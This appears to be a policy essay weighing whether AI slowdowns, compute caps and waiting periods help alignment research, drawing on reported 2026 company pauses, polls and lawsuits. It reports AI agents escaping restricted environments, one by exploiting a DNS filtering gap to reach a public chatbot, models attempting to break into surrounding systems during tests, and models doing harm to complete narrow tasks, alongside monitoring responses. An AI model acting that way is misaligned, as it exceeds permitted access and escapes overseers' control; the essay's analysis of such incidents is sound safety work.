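If safety research does not advance capabilities, tight restraint makes the extra safety compute about three times as valuable. If it advances capabilities one-fifth as much as capabilities R&D does, as the AI Futures Project assumes, tight restraint makes the extra compute only about a third more valuable. Above about 27%, the extra compute is less valuable under tight restraint than without it, so restraint and safety compute become substitutes. If safety research advances capabilities as much as capabilities R&D does, doing more of it under tight restraint leaves researchers with less knowledge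 when the dangerous system arrives.

Gan's results also suggest that spillovers do little harm when restraint is weak. With capabilities R&D at 50% and safety at 14.5%, a one-fifth spillover raises the risk only from 58.1% to 58.7%. A regulator would still benefit from knowing about the spillover. Because safety research would partly make up for lost capabilities R&D, the regulator could move more compute to safety without making customers worse off than planned. Under Gan's main assumptions, if the plan lets customers lose 11.5%, a regulator who doesn't know about the spillover can leave the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than it could have been.

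Larsen and Dean classify work that advances both safety and capabilities as capabilities R&D, which keeps spillovers from undermining the cap. A company can do more of this work only by doing less of something else under the cap. The compute outside the cap goes to work that doesn't advance capabilities, which gives researchers a reason to look for safety methods with small spillovers.

The drawback is that mixed work has to compete with everything else under the cap. A company might choose projects mainly by how much they improve its products, and so drop a training method that would make its models much safer but only slightly more capable. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on total R&D compute and a progressive tax on use below the cap. If that total included safety research, all alignment experiments would face the same competition, and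 the tax would make them more expensive.

The AI Futures Project suggests that companies publish the results of everything they do with their safety compute, and nearly all of the code, to avoid having to judge what counts as safety research. A company could still use that compute for capabilities R&D, but it would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with its competitors. The share of compute required for safety could start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misuse all of it, and rise to about 25% if the research turned out well.

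Publication also has drawbacks. Companies might keep their most advanced models and methods out of the experiments they publish, which would make the results less relevant to the most important systems. Competitors in China could also read any capabilities findings. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve some secrets, as long as companies still published any progress on capabilities. Someone would then still have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, but only for the work that companies wanted to keep secret.

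### Whether safety research gets what a cap releases

A cap limits one use of compute and lets companies choose among the others. Some supporters of pacing are happy for much of the freed compute to go to customers. IFP, a US think tank, defines pacing as moving resources away from risky automated AI R&D once that R&D crosses a threshold, and says the resources could go toward spreading AI through the economy faster, among other uses.

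Companies also have good reasons to give freed compute to customers. According to Gan, Anthropic has told US securities regulators that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. So a chip moved from capabilities R&D to customers starts earning money, while one moved to alignment research mostly doesn't. Anthropic has estimated that safety received about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. The White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised to monitor and audit their models, doesn't require them to devote any particular amount of compute to safety.

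Alignment research gains from a cap on capabilities R&D even if all the compute it frees goes to customers. By Gan's formulas, cutting capabilities R&D from 64% to 19% of a company's compute gives researchers about 84% more time before the dangerous system arrives, again ignoring growth in total compute. Raising safety research from 4% to 11% speeds it up by only about a third. With both changes, researchers learn about 2.4 times as much in the time available as they would without the cap, compared with 1.8 times if customers get all the freed compute.

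Getting the rest of that benefit probably requires a minimum amount of compute for safety as well as a cap on capabilities. The AI Futures Project would let companies meet part or all of such a minimum by donating compute to nonprofits that work on AI safety, which might use it better than a company with other priorities. But a minimum guarantees only that the chips are available. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents given open-ended research questions left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Until agents get better at such questions, alignment research will need people who know which experiments are worth running.

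## Do the two compete for political capital and people?

Few people know enough about advanced AI to do alignment research or to advise a government on slowing AI down, and many of them could do either. Donors' money and officials' time for AI safety are also limited. Advocates who demand a slowdown and don't get it may lose the goodwill they need to persuade lawmakers to require safety tests or companies to let in outside evaluators.

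### The debate about buying time

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* that about 80% of alignment researchers were trying to solve alignment directly, and that only about 50% should be. The rest would work on "buying time", for instance by explaining the risks to AI companies, developing tests that reveal dangerous models, or running experiments that make theoretical worries concrete.

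Their main argument is that a delay helps everyone who works on alignment. Suppose one of N equally productive alignment researchers spends a year working on delay instead. The field recovers that lost year if the delay gives each of the other N − 1 researchers an extra 1/(N − 1) of a year, which is about 29 hours in a field of 300 and three hours in a field of 3,000. Work on delay therefore becomes more valuable as the alignment field grows.

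In a comment on the essay, a reader named Linch guessed that there were about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing capabilities. Naively, that would make buying time 100 times less efficient than alignment research. If AI progress depended only on how many people worked on it, persuading one of the 30,000 to stop for a year would delay dangerous AI by less than 18 minutes, and persuading about 100 of them would delay it by 29 hours.

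Linch's figures were rough guesses in 2022 and are certainly out of date. In July 2026, more than four times as many people signed a statement about pacing AI as Linch had estimated were working on alignment. But the objection doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Its weak point is the assumption that advocates have to persuade researchers one at a time, when a law or a company's decision can slow thousands at once. The ratio doesn't measure how hard it is to bring about such a law or decision, which is what matters.

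The case for switching also depends on how productive the researcher is. Larsen and colleagues thought the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If 15 of the 300 are each 50 times as productive as the others, an ordinary researcher breaks even by delaying dangerous AI for about eight and a half hours, while one of the top 15 has to delay it by more than 18 days. Larsen and colleagues therefore wanted people with a reasonable chance of being among the best to stay in alignment research, but admitted that it is extremely hard to tell which of the more promising junior researchers will be.

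Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the world would get a lot worse if more people followed this advice, although he considered buying time one of the best things he himself could do. He thought advocates would be tempted to exaggerate or lie, and that a community organized around politics would stop thinking clearly. He also worried that telling people how powerful AI will become mostly makes them want to help build it. He believed talented people who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mainly brought dangerous AI closer.

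If Habryka is right, a campaign to slow down AI could harm alignment research even without drawing any researchers away from it. The research depends on people admitting that they are confused, which is a hard habit to keep while trying to win a political argument. This seems to me a better reason to keep the two kinds of work in separate organizations than to do less of either.

### Whether they need the same people

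Larsen and colleagues listed the skills each kind of work needs. Alignment research calls for abstract thinking, new ideas, and the ability to work for long periods with little guidance and much confusion. Buying time calls for clear communication, good experimental design, and the ability to strengthen other people's ideas and understand how capabilities researchers think. Both need a good knowledge of machine learning and the arguments about AI risk.

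The lists suggest that many people would be much better at one than the other. AI agents may widen that difference. They already do well on alignment problems whose solutions can be scored, so the researchers who remain hardest to replace are those who can work on vague, conceptual problems. Larsen and colleagues least wanted to move these people. A treaty also needs lawyers, diplomats and chip engineers, few of whom would otherwise do alignment research.

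Slowing AI and alignment probably compete most for people who can evaluate AI systems. Larsen and colleagues counted an evaluation project led by Beth Barnes, which later became METR, as a way to buy time. Alignment researchers now use the same work to learn how models misbehave, companies use it to check whether their safeguards work, and it may one day help to verify a slowdown. Only three people investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, and every additional company or treaty that needs embedded evaluators will draw on the same small group. Training more evaluators would therefore help both alignment and efforts to slow AI.

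Researchers sometimes have to choose between working on alignment and pushing for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, a leading researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and told the BBC that without a slowdown there was a strong chance "we could all die in the immediate future", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Soon afterward, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. It is impossible to say how much Coxon influenced them, since Amodei gave other reasons in his essay. But if one resignation gained the whole field even a few days, it was probably a good trade.

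### What a failed demand costs

Complementarity affects how much goodwill a slowdown is worth, though it doesn't make the cost disappear. Suppose a law requiring safety tests would lower the risk from AI by 3 percentage points, and a slowdown would lower it by 5. Advocates who ask only for the tests have a 60% chance of getting them, but if they also ask for a slowdown, that chance falls to 45%. If the two measures together lower the risk by 8 points, which is just their sum, asking for a slowdown is worthwhile only if it has at least a 9% chance of success. If they are complements and together lower the risk by 12 points, a chance of about 7% is enough. (Both figures treat the two outcomes as independent.)

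A demand for a slowdown might instead make safety tests easier to get by making them look moderate. Social scientists call this a radical flank effect. In two online experiments, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that a radical faction can increase support for a moderate faction of the same movement, but the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from a radical agenda. MIRI's call for a halt that could last decades is a radical agenda without radical tactics, so these experiments give little reason to expect it to make milder proposals more popular. The experiments also measured people's opinions of a group, which may not predict whether a legislature passes a bill.

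Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that advocates should judge a pause by what governments would realistically implement, which may be very different from the ideal version. Belrose expected such a pause to damage safety work. Governments would require approval for safety research in case it also advanced capabilities, slowing it much as drug regulation slows medical research. The least cautious researchers would move to companies in countries without a pause. The debate over when to lift the pause would become a culture war, almost unrelated to the state of the research.

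A well-designed slowdown can prevent some of this. Larsen and Dean's cap on computing power, for example, would restrict only the safety research that also advances capabilities. Belrose also objected that a pause would leave alignment researchers with nothing better to study than GPT-4. That was a good objection in 2023, and it still applies to a very long halt, but a pause today would leave them with much more useful models to study.

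A pause that fails could make later ones harder to get. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're not ready*, saw some value in a strong moratorium even if domestic enforcement began weakly. He hoped its signal to other countries would lead to better enforcement and progress on protective measures, though he had very low confidence in this. He contrasted such a moratorium with a pause based on executive orders, which the next party in power would probably overturn.

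Suppose a hurried attempt at a slowdown now has a 20% chance of working, and a well-prepared one in two years has a 50% chance. If failing now cuts the later attempt's chance to 40%, trying now raises the overall chance of success from 50% to 52%. If failing now cuts it to 25%, trying now lowers the overall chance to 40%. Carlsmith suggests that early attempts are good practice, which is a reason to expect something like the first case, while the culture war Belrose describes would produce the second.

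Advocates who stay out of the politics of pacing until everyone is ready, hoping to protect alignment research, may end up with a form of restraint that is worse for that research. Leicht expects the speed of AI progress to alarm politicians sooner or later. Without a better option, he thinks, they would shut down a lab or two, ban the deployment of new models, or order companies to use all their compute for outside customers. The last of these would leave no compute for safety research.

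### Voters and politicians

Belrose's prediction of a culture war has come true only in part. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late September survey of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely to say it was developing too quickly (76%), but 54% of Republicans agreed.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A little under half thought the same about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports similar results from a September poll, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That is much more encouraging for supporters of pacing than for supporters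 of a long halt.

Politicians are further apart. President Trump rejected the companies' calls for a slowdown within days, arguing that the US was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Republicans have largely taken the same position, while several Democratic leaders and candidates have called for sweeping regulation. Trump's remarks hadn't persuaded most Republicans that AI was moving at the right speed when Labow's survey began about 11 days later. But two weeks is a short time, and voters often follow their party's leaders eventually.

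Advocates would gain little by siding with one party. In Labow's survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

Supporters of pacing shouldn't count on support from the whole 64%, because people who agree that AI is moving too fast may want quite different things. Ortutay and Sanders found that protecting workers mattered to voters about as much as keeping AI under human control. But the pacing proposals that limit capabilities R&D would mostly move compute to customers, which could put AI into workplaces sooner. A truck driver who wants to slow down AI because he fears for his job might feel cheated by a policy that slows research but speeds up the spread of self-driving trucks. A law that slowed the use of AI at work without limiting research inside AI companies would do little for alignment.

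### Lawsuits and chip controls

Companies that slow down together take a legal risk that alignment research mostly avoids. On September 18, four AI chatbot subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. As Huamani reports, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day he published it. They also cite the statement AI employees signed in July as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

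The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The suit therefore obstructs private agreements and gives companies another reason to seek a law. It could also discourage cooperation on alignment. Two companies that discuss which training methods are too dangerous are also discussing what each won't build, and a cautious lawyer might advise them not to meet.

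Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. Here a demand for restraint might hurt alignment researchers, because a waiver limited to technical safety research might be easier to get if nobody had mentioned a slowdown.

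Amodei's essay also met with suspicion abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) explains that, along with a slowdown, he wanted the US to withhold powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on smuggling. TechRadar also attributes the Cold War comparison to Beijing, but the comparison seems to have come from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. The spokesperson for China's foreign ministry was milder. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he criticizes "confrontation and vicious competition" and calls for open and inclusive development, without mentioning the Cold War.

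China's government isn't hostile to the subject of AI risk. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Beijing objected to the Anthropic CEO's call at least partly because it combined a slowdown with measures to keep China behind.

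Amodei has a reason for that combination, since the chip controls protect the lead that would let the US slow down alone. But they also make it easier for China to dismiss the slowdown as a trick. An advocate who thinks alignment needs only an extra year might reasonably accept that drawback, but one who thinks it needs many years, and therefore a treaty, should worry about it much more.

### When safety work makes restraint look unnecessary

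Alignment research can also reduce political support for slowing AI development. If officials see companies fix one safety problem after another, they may conclude that nobody needs to slow down.

Belrose used that reasoning in an essay, which argued that alignment research had made great strides, that it was hard to imagine GPT-4 being much more aligned than it was, and that a pause would interrupt this progress. A year earlier, Habryka had complained that outreach to machine learning researchers left many of them thinking that OpenAI had aligned its language models, or that a little more training on human feedback would be enough.

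Officials would be right to want less delay if research had removed most of the danger, but not if they were assuming that methods which work on today's models will also work on models that people can no longer supervise. A weak safety case could mislead them in the same way if auditors approved it. Researchers can make this mistake less likely by stating the limits of their evidence. The trial by Chen and colleagues, for example, provides encouraging evidence about models a few times larger than the ones their agents worked on, but almost no evidence about superintelligence.

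Researchers at AI companies have an additional problem, because their employers benefit when officials feel reassured. The researchers can offset this by saying publicly that they still want the option to slow down, and many have.

### Demands that serve both aims

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development (up from 1,134 on July 28, as reported in Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They wrote that the world may need the option to buy time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, so they want restraint largely because of the safety work it would make possible.

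The signers include people who lead alignment work, such as Anca Dragan at Google and Summer Yue at Meta, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Evidently, many people who know the field well don't think they have to choose between the two. But signing a statement takes only a few minutes, so a signature shows little about what they would give up for a slowdown. They also asked only for the ability to slow down. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort has to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

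Testing and audits are the clearest cases in which a single political effort can help both aims. The same embedded evaluators can check a company's promise to slow down and its alignment methods. A politician who doubts that AI will ever need to slow down can still vote for a law that requires these evaluators. If that politician later changes their mind, evaluators who can verify a slowdown will already be in place.

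Other forms of pacing attract supporters who care little about safety rules. Leicht distinguishes three forms, which he wants to combine in sequence: limits on resources such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before continuing, and limits on the speed of progress itself. Only the safety standards require agreement on what makes a model safe. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from R&D to serving customers. Leicht hears something similar from the investor David Sacks, who is skeptical about recursive self-improvement and would rather companies build great products.

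Such allies make a slowdown more likely, but they may not want the safety work that is supposed to accompany it. Leicht argues that pacing could be good policy for people who oppose heavy regulation, because slower progress would give society time to adapt and reduce the need for other measures. A company might then support a mild slowdown to avoid safety requirements. That bargain would gain time without ensuring that anyone used it for alignment research, so advocates who accept help from these allies should ask for the same law to require a minimum amount of safety research.

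## When companies have slowed down or promised to, did safety work gain?

OpenAI promised a minimum amount of compute for safety research, but apparently never delivered it. In July 2023, the company announced a team that would work out within four years how to align superintelligence, and pledged it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

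The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it didn't cover compute that OpenAI acquired later. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a fifth of what it has today is only 1.25% of what it will have in two years. OpenAI didn't publish regular updates on how much compute the team received, so outsiders learned about the shortfall mainly from people who had left or were willing to talk to reporters.

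In its first responsible scaling policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. As far as is publicly known, it never paused training because of this promise. The policy did create a deadline for some safety work, since Anthropic needed stronger protections before it could release models that might help people make biological weapons. It introduced those protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but they were meant to prevent misuse and theft, not misalignment.

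Anthropic dropped the clause in February 2026. According to Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A promise to hold back is most useful when competition makes holding back difficult, which is when Anthropic withdrew it. Such policies usually allow for such changes. METR's list of their common elements includes both conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policies.

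Anthropic also set itself safety goals with target dates that February. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed one on October 6, almost three months early, by building an automated system that looks for ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. A goal with a date and a test is much easier to check than a promise of a share of compute, though this goal was again about misuse.

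### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, both times after agents had escaped from a restricted environment. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules.

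OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives the fullest account of the first slowdown. By then, the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and was still holding back its largest planned run. It restarted that run on August 28. Sam Altman explained that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

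Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources toward safety. In its own account, OpenAI doesn't say how many staff or how much research compute it moved, but it estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as running the models being monitored. If a company used half of its compute to run monitored models, monitoring would take another tenth of the total. That would be a lot of compute for safety, but it would go toward catching misbehavior rather than research on how to prevent it.

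The slowdown probably interrupted some alignment research too. Under the new rules, many experiments had to stop until engineers moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so alignment research gained an advantage over capabilities research. But it may still have made less progress than in an ordinary August.

OpenAI's best evidence of progress on alignment is in its *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026). The company gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and checked whether they tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, even allowing for the possibility that Astra recognized the tests. But OpenAI credits several long-running projects, some of which changed how it pretrains its models,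 so a two-week pause can't explain most of the gain.

The second pause followed an escape on September 20, when an agent assigned to look up information got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. It used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluating its newest models and running them with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that the two pauses came within three months. OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Judging by the announcements, the pause lasted about four weeks.

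The September escape suggests that the work in August had done some good. The company's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The alignment training worked less well, since it already penalized escapes of this kind and the agent escaped anyway. OpenAI decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one with more alignment measures. This is the clearest example from the 2026 slowdowns of a pause that led to more alignment work on the model in question. Even so, OpenAI's post about resuming, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, is mostly about keeping models contained.

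Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. In August, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reported that people online were asking what evidence they would see that OpenAI had met its own standards. Some suspected AI companies might start blaming safety whenever a training run went badly. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions other cynical explanations, such as a shortage of chips or a wish to cut spending before going public.

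The last of these is at least plausible. 刘 reported that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second. But investors were also disappointed by how slowly revenue was growing, which gave OpenAI a reason not to delay new models. Altman said the pause would affect later releases and that the next model was still coming soon.

### Anthropic's pause and its delay

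Anthropic also paused some training that summer, but outsiders found out only afterward. On August 14, it said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. At the end of the month, it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Other companies could have slowed down without telling anyone, so it is hard to know which ones did.

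Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. Its models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The staff changes Anthropic announced were mainly about security. About 150 product engineers moved to teams working on security, reliability and privacy. Some pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security while product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

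So a company can quickly move people to safety work and make their return depend on results. But Nolan reports that the product engineers began moving in April, months before the incidents, so the pause can't have caused the whole shift. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that companies needed to use the additional time for serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

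Anthropic's next slowdown is a better test of whether restraint helps alignment, because no incident forced it and alignment was one of its stated purposes. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models. It had therefore delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

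Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). That is encouraging, although "safety" could again mean mostly security. Amodei didn't specify what results would be good enough to begin training when he announced the delay.

The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This is a different kind of restraint and may do little for alignment. A company can still use an unreleased model to develop the next one, and it has more chips for that work because it isn't using them to serve the model to customers.

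In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader called Archimedes asked whether the pretraining delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that somebody would blow the whistle if a delay announced so publicly were a cover for racing ahead. That seems right about an outright lie, but it would be easier to exaggerate a gap that was already in the schedule. Embedded evaluators could settle whether the delay was real if they saw the schedule from before the decision.

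The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seems. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to do much harm, though other news may have moved the price.

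Mowshowitz doubts Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He grants that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says at other times it doesn't, or circumstances dictate its choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. He also considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the example it sets justifies speeding up the race by staying in front.

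### How much time the new measures gain

Anthropic's other new measure is a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presents this as an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit. He proposes a legal version that would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it substantially.

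The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how far these waiting periods would delay two milestones:

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

By the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is probably so small because Anthropic isn't stopping its capabilities R&D. Its researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and then start the postponed run with better ones.

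All these figures are medians from a simulation with very wide ranges. The estimate for the 60-to-90-day period also assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid it for a while by improving its models in many small steps, unless regulators counted those steps together.

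In the earlier example of a 20% risk that halves every year, a delay of two or three days would lower the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. Four weeks would lower it by about one point, and 3.5 to 5 months by about four or five points. So the legal waiting period could do some real good, but the extra time from the pretraining delay would do almost none.

It could still help alignment by changing what people work on. Two or three extra days would give a field of 3,000 alignment researchers about 20 person-years of work. The 100 people Anthropic is moving to safety would do as much in less than 11 weeks if they all worked on alignment and were as productive as those researchers. So whether they return to their old jobs in January may matter more than the delay itself.

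The 14-day wait could help in a similar way because, as Amodei describes it, safety researchers can still use the new model during that time. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every ten weeks, these researchers would have the best model to themselves for a fifth of the time.

Critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then gain only 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. In his view, a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

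As he says, his estimate of 84 days is generous because he assumes that capabilities research makes no progress during each wait. The AI Futures Project's estimates are lower because researchers can keep working with older models.

The best defense of the 14-day wait is that it is practice for longer ones. Lifland wants a much longer waiting period but sees value in trying out the technique. To follow the rule, Anthropic has to decide which work counts as capabilities research, keep the new model away from it, and find out whether anyone broke the rule. A company that can do this for 14 days needs few new tools to do it for 90. This is also a reason to judge the experiment by what Anthropic reports, because other companies and regulators will learn very little if it never reveals what it counted as capabilities research or how often people broke the rule.

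### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is the broadest promise of 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord contains no penalties and nothing about how fast companies may develop AI. Amodei says its steps are similar to Anthropic's decision to bring in embedded evaluators.

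OpenAI had already paused training when it signed, so the accord didn't cause that pause. Anthropic's delay came two months later, but Amodei attributes it to the company's own decision to raise its standards. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, but its audits can still reduce risk if they lead companies to put more effort into safety.

Because the accord sets no minimum for safety research, a company could keep its promises while devoting a smaller and smaller share of its compute to alignment. OpenAI's 2023 pledge did contain a number, so people could later say that the company hadn't met it. The auditors would help answer this question most by measuring how much compute goes to alignment.

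### What companies would have to publish

Safety work gained from the slowdowns of 2026, but the known gains are mostly in security and monitoring. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much alignment research gained, because few companies publish how much effort they put into safety each month.

Even if alignment research grew during a slowdown, the slowdown may not have been the reason. An incident can lead a company both to stop training and to put more people on safety, and the company might have added those people even if it had kept training. There is no good comparison group to test this. Companies that appeared to keep training heard about the same incidents and may have changed their plans too, and some may have paused in secret.

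A company could go a long way toward settling the question by publishing these figures for several months before, during and after a slowdown:

- the compute it used for alignment research, for monitoring and security, for capabilities R&D and for customers, both as totals and as shares
- what it ran on the chips that it had reserved for the postponed training
- the hours its staff worked on alignment, counted separately from security, and how long reassigned people stayed
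- how much work its AI agents did on alignment and on capabilities, and which models they ran on
- the planned date and size of each postponed training run, as recorded before the decision to delay it, and the actual date and size
- the results it required before resuming, and how its models did on those tests at the start and end of the delay

The totals are necessary because shares can mislead. Suppose a company uses 6 units of compute for safety research and 54 for capabilities R&D. If it switches off half the chips it uses for capabilities R&D, safety's share of research compute rises from 10% to 18%, even though the company runs no additional safety experiments.

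Anthropic estimated that safety received about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, but showing a change would require estimates from other periods. Figures from a company that didn't slow down would be almost as important. If safety compute grew by 50% at a company that delayed its training and by 40% at a similar one that didn't, the delay would explain at most a small part of the increase.
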